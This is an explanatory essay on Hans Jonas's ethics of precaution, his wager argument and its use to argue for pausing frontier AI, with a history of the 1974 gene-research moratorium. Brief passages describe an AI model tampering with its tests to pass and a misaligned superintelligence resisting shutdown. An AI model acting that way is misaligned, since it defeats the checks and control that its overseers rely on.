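# Hans Jonas's Ethics of Precaution as an Argument for Pausing or Slowing Frontier AI

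## Hans Jonas, frontier AI and what a pause would stop

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-Jewish philosopher who turned to the ethics of technology late in life. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), he argued that nobody has the right to wager humanity's existence on a technology, whatever it promises. Jonas had nuclear war, ecological damage and genetic engineering in mind. Since 2023 a few writers have applied his argument to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) to defend a pause in training stronger models. Far more people want a pause for similar reasons but don't mention Jonas.

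Jonas came from a liberal middle-class family in Mönchengladbach and studied under Martin Heidegger, whose analysis of human existence guided his first work, on the Gnostic religions of late antiquity. He fled Germany in 1933, according to *On the 30th Anniversary of the Death of Hans Jonas* (2023), a memorial note from his German publisher, Suhrkamp Verlag. He went by way of England to Jerusalem and later volunteered for the British army. When he returned to Germany in 1945 as a soldier of the Jewish Brigade, he learned that the Nazis had murdered his mother at Auschwitz. Wiese (2005), in *Jonas, Hans*, attributes Jonas's later passion in defending the value of life to his confrontation with Nazi inhumanity. Jonas never forgave Heidegger for endorsing Nazism. Heidegger's lack of remorse afterwards troubled him most, according to Chernilo (2017) in *Responsibility*. Jonas left for Canada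 in 1949. He taught at the New School for Social Research in New York from 1955 until he retired in 1976, according to The New School's *Hans Jonas*.

Jonas began work on the book in about April 1972, according to Nielsen-Sikora (2015), in *Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?*. He wanted to give a secular philosophical basis to duties towards people who do not exist yet. He argued that living things strive to go on living, so life has value for them, and inferred from this that life ought to continue. Many philosophers reject this step from "is" to "ought". The book is long and hard to read, but it sold more than 200,000 copies in Germany alone, according to Chacón Aguirre (2023), in *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*. At the start of Jonas's *Das Prinzip Verantwortung in der technisch-industriellen Welt* (1990), the interviewer attributes some of the book's fame to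 West Germany's chancellor, who named it when asked what he was taking on holiday. In 1987 the German book trade gave Jonas its Peace Prize. Chacón Aguirre also counts the book among the sources of the phrase "precautionary principle", and sees an echo of Jonas in the responsibility for future generations that Germany wrote into its constitution in 1994. The first credit is generous, since Jonas never uses the phrase.

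### The imperative and Kant's test

The rule behind the book's English title already appears in an article from the years when he was writing it. "Act so that the effects of your action", Jonas wrote in *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life." He gave it a negative form as well, which forbids effects that are "destructive of the future possibility of such life". (Chacón Aguirre quotes the positive form with "on Earth" at the end. The 1973 article does not have those words there.)

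Jonas meant his rule as a successor to the categorical imperative of Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could will everybody to follow. A generation might decide to live as well as it can and let humanity end with it. Kant's test, as Jonas reads it, is a test of logic, and this plan passes because everyone could adopt it without contradiction. The plan fails under Jonas's rule because of what it does to the people who would have come later. Kant had other formulas, including the one about never treating people merely as means, but Jonas thought that one had the same limit, since it too concerns people who are alive at the same time.

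Jonas also meant his rule for public policy, while Kant's was for the individual, who imagines everybody doing the same as a thought experiment. Jonas focused on policy because only collective action, added up over years, has effects on the scale that worried him. Many people really do take part in such action, so nobody has to imagine it spreading.

Jonas conceded that someone who sacrifices the future to the present makes no logical mistake, and that the ultimate grounding of the duty to keep humanity going "can only be metaphysical." Readers who do not share his metaphysics therefore need some other reason to accept the rule, though most would probably find one. Jonas expected people to agree readily that there should always be a world with human beings in it. He thought it was new to treat this as an obligation that binds decisions now.

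The word "genuine" is harder to interpret, and it extends the rule beyond extinction. In the 1973 article, Jonas worried about drugs to make schoolchildren want to learn and electrodes to calm aggression, which he saw as steps "from responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems". On that view, a future in which people survive but no longer direct their own lives could also break the rule. TheCollector's *Hans Jonas on Responsibility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a popular article that explicitly applies Jonas to AI, remarks that the whole imperative seems to hinge on what "genuine" means. That seems right except for extinction, which clearly breaks the rule. People disagree about whether human life would still be genuine after a given change, and the rule cannot settle the matter.

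### How developers make a frontier model

Developers train a frontier model rather than writing it line by line. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or sometimes trillions of adjustable numbers, and run an enormous quantity of text, computer code and images through it. The network predicts the next fragment of a text. A program then compares the prediction with the actual fragment and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of chips have done this for weeks or months, the model can continue almost any text. The developers then train it further, reinforcing answers that people or other models rate highly and solutions to mathematical and programming tasks that a computer can check.

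After training a model, the developers test it and decide whether and how to release it. If they run it on their own machines and sell access, they can withdraw it later. If they publish the model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developers have no way to recall the copies. They can also keep the model for their own use, so a halt to releases would not necessarily halt training.

A common rule of thumb gives the size of the main training run:

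C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of adjustable numbers in the network and D the number of text fragments it trains on. With 100 billion adjustable numbers and 10 trillion fragments, C is about 6 × 10²⁴. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 190 years to do that many, and frontier runs are larger. People can train small language models in a basement, but not models of this size, although TheCollector's article says that large language models can be trained in the basement of any house. Developers know C before they start, and a run of this size needs a data centre, which is hard to hide. Computing power is therefore a convenient measure for setting a limit, and many proposals for a pause use it.

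The developers do not know beforehand what the model will be able to do. They can use small trial runs to forecast its average prediction error, which falls quite smoothly as computing power grows. But average error is a poor guide to whether a model can, for example, find a security flaw in a program or plan a laboratory experiment. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. Someone measuring only single steps would see a modest improvement, even though the model had gone from usually failing the task to usually completing it. Real tasks are messier than this, and some abilities do grow predictably. Others turn up only after release, when users find better instructions or connect the model to new tools, so failing a test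 is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

In 1973 Jonas complained that predictive knowledge lags behind the technical knowledge that gives people their power to act, and he wanted ethics to include admitting this ignorance. He was thinking of remote effects, such as damage to the biosphere that builds up over generations. His complaint applies at least as well to frontier AI, because developers cannot fully describe what they have made even on the day they finish it.

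Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers or users intend. This is hard because training reinforces whatever scores well, which may differ from what anybody wanted. For example, a model scored on whether its programs pass a set of tests can learn to write good programs, but it can also learn to tamper with the tests. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A misaligned model of modest ability is a nuisance or a local danger, and people can switch it off. The more drastic proposals stem from the fear that a misaligned superintelligence might be able to stop people from switching it off.

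### What "pause" can mean

People use the word "pause" for at least four proposals. The best known is the six-month halt that the signatories of an open letter requested in March 2023. During such a halt, developers do not train models above a stated level of ability or computing power. Nearly everything else continues, including public use of released models, the training of smaller models, alignment research and chip production. After six months, the halted training resumes unless somebody extends the halt.

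An indefinite moratorium stops the same training runs but has no end date, so training can resume only if somebody acts to lift it. Existing models stay in use here too. As training methods improve, a given level of ability tends to need less computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power would come to allow more capable models. This matters little over six months, but over decades enforcers would have to keep lowering the limit or else restrict research into better methods.

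Under a slowdown, developers keep training and releasing larger models, but with longer gaps between them, longer tests before each release, or a cap on how fast computing power may grow. If developers would otherwise quadruple the computing power of their largest runs every year, a hundredfold increase takes them about 3.3 years. If they may only double it each year, the same increase takes about 6.6 years. The extra three years or so give everyone else time to study the models along the way and write laws, which helps only if someone uses it.

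A conditional ban lasts until somebody meets a stated condition, such as a convincing showing of safety. It can cover all training above some level, or only attempts to build superintelligence, which would leave most of the AI industry largely unaffected. Work towards meeting the condition has to continue, or the ban could never end. How restrictive the ban is depends on the condition. If nobody could ever meet it, the ban is in effect an indefinite moratorium, and if a company can meet it with a week of routine tests, the ban is closer to a licence.

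A conditional ban of this sort also puts the burden of proof on developers to show that a system is safe, rather than on critics to show that it is dangerous. The philosopher Robert Spaemann drew a similar conclusion from Jonas's ethics in *Laudatio* (1987), his speech at that year's prize ceremony. He argued that where damage to life on Earth threatens to be vast and irreversible, harmlessness must be proved from now on, and people should act against suspected causes before the science is beyond dispute. Spaemann was talking about environmental disasters, and this rule is his own interpretation of Jonas.

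Jonas's rule seems to support a conditional ban better than a fixed-term pause or a slowdown. If the rule forbids a gamble with humanity's existence today, it will still forbid it in six months, unless someone has learned how to make it safe or found that it never was such a gamble. Defenders of the six-month halt can fairly answer that the six months are for learning, but then what is learned should decide when training resumes, which is close to a conditional ban. A slowdown is even harder to derive from the rule because, although it may well lower the risk, it lets developers take the same gamble later.

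Jonas argued that nobody may stake humanity's existence, or the chance of a genuinely human life, on a gamble, however good the prize. The argument for a pause on these grounds is that training ever more capable AI models is such a gamble as long as nobody can show that the models will stay under human control, so developers should stop until somebody can.

Only the first of those sentences is Jonas's. The other two come from people who apply his ethics to AI, and most of the dispute is about those two. One objection is that a pause has its own dangers, so a rule strict enough to forbid going on might also forbid stopping. Another is that no pause can last among competing companies and states. The third is that a pause gives up AI's benefits, including cures that would come too late for people who are ill now.

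## 1972–1979: Jonas's case against wagering humanity's existence

Jonas's 1973 article began as a lecture at a congress of scholars of religion in Los Angeles in September 1972. He opened with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human beings, who cross the winter sea, plough the earth every year and snare the birds. Jonas noted how little harm these activities did to nature. In the chorus the earth never tires, so people could treat nature as they liked, and ethics concerned only how they treated each other inside the city. They didn't have to look far ahead either, and no one held a person who meant well and acted with care responsible for the consequences generations later.

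Jonas argued that modern technology ended this arrangement because its effects can reach the whole planet and are irreversible. The effects also accumulate, so each generation acts in a world that earlier technology has already altered, and experience is a poor guide. Success makes it harder to stop, because people need more technology to manage what they have built, and the rewards of doing so tempt them to go further. Jonas thought people's foresight and judgement had both fallen behind their power to act. Wisdom would be the best remedy, but since people lack it, he took their ignorance as a reason for restraint.

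The lecture falls well short of calling for a ban. It contains no wager argument, and Jonas did not specify how much restraint he wanted or who should impose it. He did see a political obstacle. "The non-existent has no lobby", so governments answer to people who can complain now, and future people will be able to complain only after those who harmed them are dead.

He also admitted that he was stuck. Fear can make people careful about dangers that will affect them personally, but Jonas doubted that it would work for distant ones, especially when the beginnings look small and innocent. Awe of something sacred might work better, but religion had lost its influence, and he blamed modern science for destroying the idea of a norm. He tried to solve this problem in his 1979 book. Its second chapter starts from fear, which he had largely given up on for this purpose in 1972.

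### The heuristics of fear

The heuristics of fear is a method for finding out what people must protect by imagining what a technology could destroy. Jonas thought that people know what they don't want much sooner than what they do want. Most of us would struggle to define human dignity but can recognise an outrage against it at once. He therefore wrote that "moral philosophy must consult our fears prior to our wishes" (p. 27 of the English edition). *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) discusses this passage.

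Jonas treats fear for people who will live in 300 years as a task, because it doesn't arise by itself the way fear of nearby danger does. According to *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, he asks people to develop forecasting until it gives a vivid picture of what an innovation might do, and then to train themselves to let that picture affect them. Otherwise the forecasts would only satisfy idle curiosity.

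Suppose a government wants to replace its judges with an AI system that makes fewer mistakes. If only mistakes count, this is an improvement. Someone who follows Jonas's method will also imagine the country a century later, when nobody knows how to judge a case any more. If he recoils from that prospect, he may discover that it matters to him that people judge one another. His reaction doesn't show that the forecast is right or that human judges are worth the extra mistakes.

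Jonas accepted that much and called the method a useful first word in the search for the good, though not the last. Franzini Tibaldeo stresses that Jonas did not derive any duty from fear, which only shows people what is at stake and gives them a motive to act. Jonas wanted fear to counterbalance hope, not to paralyse anyone. He granted that hope and daring should lead in some periods, but thought his own was not one of them. That judgement was about the late twentieth century, so anyone who applies his ethics to AI has to make it afresh.

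The reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books asks whether people can take their norms for a good life from the extreme threats they face. They probably can't, but a ban on certain gambles needs only some agreement about what people must not lose, rather than a full account of the good life.

A more serious weakness is that people fear what they can picture easily. A film about killer robots is likely to frighten them more than a slow loss of skills, whichever is more probable, so the method is better at discovering values than at ranking dangers. Its warnings are also hard to check afterwards. Jonas pointed out that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, and thought it unjust to mock the alarmists when things turn out well. That's fair, but a warning that worked can look just like a false alarm. People still argue about whether the programmers who fixed computers before the year 2000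 prevented a disaster or wasted a lot of money.

### The priority of the bad prognosis

Fear doesn't tell people what to do when one expert forecasts a disaster and another forecasts great benefits. Jonas proposed giving more weight to the forecast of disaster when the stakes are very high and knowledge is poor, instead of the usual practice of going with the better-supported forecast. Gabriel (2018) reproduces the passage, from page 70 of the German edition, in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*, a handout for students in Vienna. In the passage, Jonas starts from the worry that remote effects are too uncertain for ethics to guide anyone. He makes that uncertainty the reason for a rule people can follow without waiting for better forecasts, which is to listen more to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of salvation.

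Jonas had three reasons for weighting the decision this way. One was the size and speed of technological change. Evolution changes living things a little at a time and makes countless mistakes, but each does little damage and the rest of life carries on. Large-scale technology takes big steps quickly, and whole societies may depend on an error before anyone notices it. This comparison understates evolution's failures, since most of the species that ever lived have died out. Still, evolution has had millions of years to sort the failures from the successes, and engineers have far less time.

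Jonas's second reason for taking the bad forecast seriously is momentum. People are free to take or refuse the first step, but afterwards investments, habits and competitors make each further step harder to refuse. Momentum may therefore remove the chance to correct course later, which optimists usually count on, so people have to heed the bad forecast at the beginning, when it is least certain.

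The third reason is that the thing at risk is irreplaceable. Human beings inherited their capacity for knowledge and responsibility from a very long evolution, and nobody could recreate it. On pages 32 and 33 of the English edition, which Franzini Tibaldeo quotes, Jonas speaks of a supreme duty to keep this inheritance intact. The argument seems to depend mostly on this reason. If people could recover from any error, big steps and momentum would make errors more damaging, but people could always try again. If a technology fails to bring a hoped-for improvement, people can look for it elsewhere, but they cannot do so after extinction.

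The rule concerns what to do and leaves open what to believe. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a draft for a workshop on climate ethics, illustrates the difference with fire insurance. One adviser puts the chance that your house will burn down this year at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. You think there is a 60% chance that the first adviser is right and a 40% chance that the second is. A policy costs $200, and the payout would be worth $500,000 to you. If you simply trust the first adviser, the policy is worth $50 and you should turn it down. If you take both into account, the chance of a fire is

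0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046

and the policy is worth $230. You should therefore buy it, even though you think that the more worried adviser is probably wrong.

But the insurance argument supports only part of Jonas's position. Insurance priced at $300 would not be worth buying, because the larger loss gives the bad forecast more weight without automatically making it decisive. Jonas wants the bad forecast to be decisive whenever humanity is at stake. He requires only that the possibility of disaster be well grounded, which excludes "mere fearful fantasies". On page 32, in a passage Rendall quotes, he writes that such a possibility takes priority even over equally well-grounded hopes. To justify this, he needs the wager argument.

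### The wager argument step by step

Anyone who acts without knowing the outcome is betting, and Jonas asks what people may stake. He allows them to stake other people's interests, as long as they don't do it lightly. Strictly speaking, nobody should gamble with what belongs to others, but human lives are so entangled that a complete ban would make it impossible to act. A driver puts pedestrians at risk, for example, and a farmer who tries a new crop risks the family's income.

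Staking everything other people have, including their lives, is much harder to justify. Jonas allows it in extreme cases, such as when a leader takes a nation into a war it may not survive because the alternative is enslavement. The leader acts for the sake of the people whose lives are at risk, to avert the worst thing that could happen to them. The same leader could not stake the nation's survival on a plan to make it rich. On page 79 of the German edition, in another passage that Gabriel reproduces, Jonas writes that only averting the greatest evil can justify staking everything, and that bringing about the greatest good never can, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He adds that this excludes the great ventures of technology, because they aim at steady improvement and, at their most ambitious, a paradise on earth.

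Finally, Jonas leaves open whether individuals have a right to end their own lives, but denies that humanity has such a right. Even a unanimous vote by one generation would not justify the risk, because humanity's existence does not belong to that generation. He concludes that nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (p. 37 of the English edition).

Jonas doesn't number his steps, and he leaves some of them implicit, but the argument comes to roughly this:

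1. Almost every action stakes some of other people's interests, so doing this cannot always be wrong.
2. A person who stakes everything others have must do it for their sake and to avert a supreme evil.
3. Making life better than it is now, by however much, does not avert a supreme evil.
4. The great ventures of technology aim to make life better.
5. A venture that could end humanity, or destroy what makes it human, stakes everything that present and future people have.
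6. Humanity ought to exist, and no generation may consent to its end.
7. Therefore nobody may undertake such a venture for the sake of improvement, whatever the odds.

Jonas's conclusion still allows most technology. A new drug or a faster train may harm many people without putting humanity's existence at risk. Near the end of the book, Jonas wrote that the headlong race of progress was over, but guarded progress could continue.

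The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. For someone dying of cancer, a cure is hardly an improvement on an already tolerable life. Jonas's own wording supports this objection, because he contrasts improvement both with saving what exists and with remedying what is unbearable, and some of what people hope to get from technology is remedy. He never gives a test for telling improvement from remedy.

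Jonas could reply that the evil a gamble is meant to remove must be as grave as what the gamble puts at risk. Cancer is unbearable for those who have it, but humanity has always lived with it, so it cannot justify a risk to everyone alive and everyone who might come later. This reply is good when the danger is extinction, but it doesn't reduce the harm that refusing a cure would do to people with cancer.

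On page 79 Jonas permits a total stake to avert the greatest evil, while on page 37 he forbids staking humanity at all. He probably meant the exception to cover nations and other groups but not humanity as a whole, since nobody would survive to benefit if the gamble failed. But suppose an asteroid is approaching and the only device that could deflect it has a small chance of destroying all life. People would then be staking humanity whether they acted or not, so they could not obey an absolute ban. The sensible reading of Jonas is that they should choose the smaller risk. Anyone who claims that people need advanced AI to survive some other danger could make the same argument.

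### A 99% chance of doubling the future

Economists and many philosophers judge gambles by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose an option has a 99% chance of doubling the value of humanity's whole future and a 1% chance of extinction. Let the future be worth 1 if people refuse the gamble and 0 if they go extinct.

Accept: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.98

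Refuse: 1

Someone who maximises expected value would accept a gamble that could double the value of the future, provided the risk of extinction was below 50%. Jonas would refuse it at 1%, or even 0.1%, because on his view improving the future is the wrong kind of reason for staking humanity's existence.

Suppose that people receive the same offer again each time they win. Maximizing expected value means accepting every time, because each round multiplies it by 1.98. But the chance that humanity still exists falls to about 50% after 69 rounds and to less than 1% after 500. The expected value keeps rising only because the prize grows faster than the chance of survival shrinks. People who never stop accepting are almost certain to go extinct. Rendall makes a related point about real history, arguing that if humanity runs even a small existential risk century after century, it will lose sooner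 or later.

Defenders of expected value can answer that nobody will ever receive such a series of offers. But a series of ever more capable AI models, each with large benefits and a small chance of disaster, would be rather similar, though the risks would not be equal or independent. The repeated gamble is probably the best reason to share Jonas's distrust of the calculation, but it doesn't show that he is right to refuse every individual gamble.

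In many cases the two approaches agree, because a permanent doubling is a very unusual benefit. Suppose instead that a technology would double the value of only the next century, and that humanity would otherwise have 10,000 equally good centuries ahead. The gain is then a ten-thousandth of the future's value, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is enough to cancel it. At a 1% risk, the expected loss is about a hundred times the gain.

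Rendall defends Jonas's imperative of responsibility as a rule that a consequentialist (someone who judges actions by their results) ought to adopt, though people usually read it as a rival to cost-benefit analysis. On this view, giving the future proper weight would nearly always count against running apocalyptic risks, but people who judged each case separately might take such gambles too lightly, so it is simpler to rule them out. Jonas gives this reading some support in the preface, where he calls the priority of the bad prognosis a "pragmatic rule".

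The defence works when the prize is short-lived and the loss is permanent. It is much weaker for the 99% gamble, where the prize lasts as long as humanity does. A consequentialist who was sure of those figures would have to break the rule. Jonas would still follow the rule, but he can do so only because he believes people have a duty to preserve humanity that no amount of extra value can outweigh.

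### Whether any risk is too small to count

Jonas's rule would fail if it treated extinction as infinitely bad, so that any probability of it, however small, outweighed any finite prize. Rendall explains why with an old objection to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. But if the reward is infinite, anything with even a slight chance of leading to belief also has infinite expected value. The philosopher Alan Hájek gives the example of going out for a hamburger. Infinite losses cause the same trouble. Burning more coal might end humanity, but so might cutting emissions, if the cuts led to a depression, militarist governments and nuclear war. If extinction is infinitely bad, both policies are too, and nobody can choose between them. Critics of the precautionary principle, the family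 of rules against waiting for scientific certainty, make a similar complaint.

Rendall treats extinction as an enormous but finite loss, so that probabilities matter again. Jonas's own restriction to well-grounded dangers instead concerns the evidence for a danger and sets no minimum probability. Climate change easily passes this test, since scientists understand the mechanism and have good reason to think that higher emissions are more dangerous than lower ones. Rendall also considers a case adapted from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which television broadcasts attract aliens who destroy the earth. This danger is purely speculative, and it is just as easy to imagine the aliens rescuing us.

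Some well-grounded dangers are still very improbable. Before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Arthur Compton considered the chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Rendall thinks this was reasonable even if the chance was only about three in a million. With today's population of about eight billion, that chance corresponds to 24,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations, so it is not negligible. The scientists went ahead with the test in July 1945. Earlier in the project, they could have appealed to Jonas's exception because many of them feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

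Ignoring every risk below a fixed threshold would let people break a large risk into small pieces. If they ignore any risk below 1 in 10,000 and then carry out 10,000 independent projects that each fall just short of it, the chance that at least one of them ends humanity is about 63%. A sensible limit would have to cover the total risk. Rendall concludes that the imperative can avoid paralysis only if it applies to a small number of truly apocalyptic risks. Jonas applied it more broadly and counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats. Some probabilities must be too small to count, or nobody could do anything, but he gives no figure.

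The disputed estimates of AI risk are not tiny. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance that AI will annihilate humanity above 95%. Torres is sceptical of the arguments behind such forecasts and regards one prominent scenario as mostly science fiction. Anyone using Jonas's rule against AI therefore has to show that the danger is well grounded. They don't have to show that disaster is likely, but they do need a plausible account of how people could lose control and some evidence that it fits the systems developers are building.

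### Why there should be people at all

The sixth premise, that humanity ought to exist, still needs a defence. In 1972 Jonas observed that all earlier ethics took the existence of people for granted. Every duty needs someone to bear it. Now that people can end humanity, preserving it becomes a duty too, because human beings are "the foothold for a moral universe" in the physical world. He thought this duty held even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness.

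In the book, Jonas develops the idea through responsibility. As far as anyone knows, only human beings can take responsibility for what they do, so if they disappeared, no responsibility would be left in the world. He infers that people's first responsibility is to keep responsibility possible (p. 99 of the English edition, quoted by Franzini Tibaldeo). This duty does not depend on whether humanity deserves to survive on its past record.

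This lets him avoid a difficulty about future people. Someone who doesn't exist has no right to be born, and Jonas doesn't claim otherwise. He writes on page 42 that people today have to protect their successors' capacity for duty more than their right to happiness. His model of responsibility is the parent, who must look after an infant that can neither demand care nor repay it. Schmidt (2017) lists the infant as the original object of responsibility in Jonas's ethics. The model explains well how a duty can be one-sided. It is less helpful on whether there must be any future people, because parents owe care to a child they have, but nobody concludes that they were obliged to have it.

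The inference on page 99 has a similar gap. Only people who make promises can keep them, and keeping them is a duty, but it doesn't follow that people have to go on making promises. Jonas tries to close the gap with a theory of purpose in nature, which Theis (2019) reconstructs in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*. A hammer has a purpose only because people make and use it for something, but a cat stalking a mouse has a purpose of its own, even if it has no plan in mind. Purposes therefore exist in nature independently of human intentions, and where there is a purpose, things can go well or badly. Jonas concludes that nature contains values, that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and that being is better than non-being. Theis admires Jonas's book but thinks this metaphysical foundation is its most problematic part.

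The standard objection is that no "ought" follows from an "is". A tapeworm strives to go on living, and some conditions are good for it, but few people would infer that there ought to be tapeworms. Jonas replies that his critics assume facts contain no values and then accuse him of error for disagreeing. Schmidt presents this reply as a charge of circularity, since separating facts from values is itself a choice based on values. The reply works against critics who think science has discovered that nature contains no values, but showing that they rely on an unproved assumption doesn't prove Jonas's own. Even if he is right about purposes, other animals would still have them after humanity had gone, so he needs a separate reason why there must be people.

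His claim that the balance of happiness doesn't matter causes another problem. For Jonas, the mere possibility of value makes existence better than nothing, but wherever things can be good they can also be bad. Most people would prefer an empty world to one whose inhabitants live in constant agony and have no purpose except to make it stop. To explain why humanity's future is different, Jonas would have to say that human life is good on the whole, or at least can be, which is the question he wanted to leave out. Many readers will grant him this, but the duty they accept will then depend on how life is likely to go, which makes it weaker than the one he claimed.

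Jonas's emphasis on responsibility gives some content to the word "genuine" in his imperative. Suppose machines feed, entertain and govern a future population that can no longer run its own affairs. These people might be perfectly content, but for Jonas that would make matters worse. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he writes on page 41 that the absence of any protest would be the gravest accusation against us. These people's lives would not be genuine, because somebody had taken away their capacity to answer for what they do. People who lived to 200 and still made their own decisions would seem to live genuine lives.

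The test helps much less with intermediate cases. For example, a future population might consult an AI system before every important decision and nearly always follow its advice. Jonas doesn't say how much they would have to decide for themselves to pass. Rendall warns that a broad reading of humanity's "essence" could bring back the threat of paralysis, since so many changes might then break the rule.

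### Extinction without suffering

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, which offers a way to test whether anyone needs Jonas's duty. On an "equivalence view", extinction is bad only to the extent that the process involves suffering or cuts lives short. On a "further-loss view", the absence of humanity afterwards is also bad. Torres counts Jonas among the further-loss theorists because Jonas thinks extinction would remove morality itself from the world. Torres holds a qualified equivalence view.

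The two views differ on one of Torres's examples, in which a superintelligence uses honest philosophical arguments to persuade everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over 120 years without violence or early deaths. An equivalence theorist would have no objection. Jonas would object as strongly as he would to a massacre of the species, because the outcome that matters most to him is the same. Many people will feel that something terrible has happened, though it is hard to identify a victim.

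A third group, the pro-extinctionists, think it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to continue. One of them, the philosopher David Benatar, argues that the absence of pain is good, while the absence of pleasure is not bad if nobody is there to miss it. But he rejects any extinction that involves killing people against their will. So if an AI system killed everyone violently, Jonas, Torres and Benatar would all condemn it, for different reasons.

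Torres also shows that people who agree on preventing "human extinction" may not mean the same thing. Some philosophers use "human" to include descendants of comparable moral status, even if they are not biological, so a takeover by suitable machines might not count as extinction. If humanity must exist because only humans can bear responsibility, as Jonas argues, then a machine that could truly bear it would seem to do just as well. Jonas did not say so, and his duty to preserve what evolution has handed down suggests that he would have disagreed. But if so, the capacity for responsibility can't be the only reason he thought humanity must exist.

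The choice between the views also affects whether the 99% gamble is permissible. If only people alive today count, a 1% chance of killing all eight billion amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is a very strong reason to refuse and requires no metaphysics. But an equivalence theorist has to weigh those deaths against whatever the living stand to gain, including lives the technology might save, and would have a much weaker objection if everyone had freely agreed to the risk. For Jonas, neither the gains nor the agreement would make the gamble permissible.

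## 1974–2006: From a moratorium on gene research to the precautionary principle and its critics

In July 1974, while Jonas was working on his book, eleven American molecular biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked colleagues around the world to put off some of their experiments. In *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge*, Berger (1978) thinks this was the first time scientists had called for a moratorium on their own research. The nearest precedent he could find was when developers of the atomic bomb advised President Truman not to use it.

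The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. They cut the DNA with enzymes and attach a piece from, say, a frog to a small ring of bacterial DNA. Then they put the ring into a bacterium, which copies the ring every time it divides. Most of the experiments used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. If a transplanted gene made the bacteria dangerous and some escaped, nobody could recapture them.

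Berg had already given up one such experiment in 1971, with a monkey virus that can cause tumours in laboratory animals, after another biologist warned him about it. In the summer of 1973, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask for a national committee on the hazards, which led to the formation of Berg's group. In its letter, the group named two kinds of experiment to put off. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to bacterial DNA that copies itself. The group advised caution with other animal genes, and the rest of the field carried on. The deferral was to last until people understood the hazards better or knew how to stop the new molecules from spreading, so it was a conditional ban on part of a field. It had no legal force, but by most accounts laboratories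 everywhere observed it.

The moratorium ended after about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They ranked experiments by possible danger and matched each class to a level of containment. Most of the work could then go ahead, though they still advised against the riskiest experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, issued detailed guidelines on the same lines. These set four grades of laboratory, from an ordinary one to the type used for biological warfare research, where staff showered on the way in and out. Researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The NIH banned a few experiments, such as transplanting the genes for botulinum toxin.

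The halt was short, but a slowdown followed. The biochemist Maxine Singer, who had co-chaired the New Hampshire conference, described it in *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), a volume of hearings from the U.S. House Committee on Science and Technology. She called it useful because it gave people time to study the results, and frustrating because good research often depends on acting quickly on an exciting idea. Some researchers destroyed material they had made in line with the Asilomar recommendations, because the NIH now prohibited it.

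Singer admitted that nobody could describe the hazards accurately or say how probable they were, so the guidelines rested on judgement and consensus. Berger called the guidelines educated guesswork. They required stricter containment for DNA from species closer to humans, so monkey DNA needed a safer laboratory than fish DNA. No experiment supported the assumption that DNA from closer species was more dangerous, and the rule did not account for the chance that a new organism might attack crops or livestock.

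The feared disasters did not happen. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* objected that the hazards had always been hypothetical, since researchers had made billions of altered bacteria in five years without harming anyone. That alone proves little, because the researchers had taken precautions. But the NIH relaxed its rules from 1979, and no epidemic followed. The fears of 1974 were probably too great, although this would have been hard to know at the time. The mistake did little harm because the halt was narrow and brief. A permanent ban on all gene transplants would have done far more harm. For example, it would have blocked the human insulin made by bacteria that American regulators approved in 1982.

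### Jonas on the freedom of research

Jonas published "Freedom of Scientific Inquiry and the Public Interest" in 1976, the year of the NIH guidelines. Oliveira and Souza (2021) set out its argument in *A ciência pode tudo?*. Jonas starts from the premise that one person's knowledge harms nobody and leaves no less for anyone else, so people should be free to think and to tell others what they find. As long as science consists only of thinking, a scientist's duties are to be honest, careful and open about results. Jonas calls science in this condition a moral island.

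But modern scientists learn about things by intervening in them, and intervening is a form of action. Freedom to act has always stopped where it endangers other people, so an experimenter cannot claim the unlimited freedom of a thinker. Jonas adds that research relies on public money, on sponsors who expect something back, and on technology for its instruments. Outside interests therefore already steer research, so scientists can hardly object to ethics as an intrusion.

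The argument applies especially well to gene research. An astronomer can observe a star without changing it, but a biologist who wants to know what a gene does may have to make a bacterium that never existed before. The danger then comes from the experiment itself, before anyone applies the results. Oliveira (2022), in *Para uma ethical turn da tecnologia*, highlights a passage in which Jonas worries about creations that escape their makers, who don't know what to do if the experiment fails.

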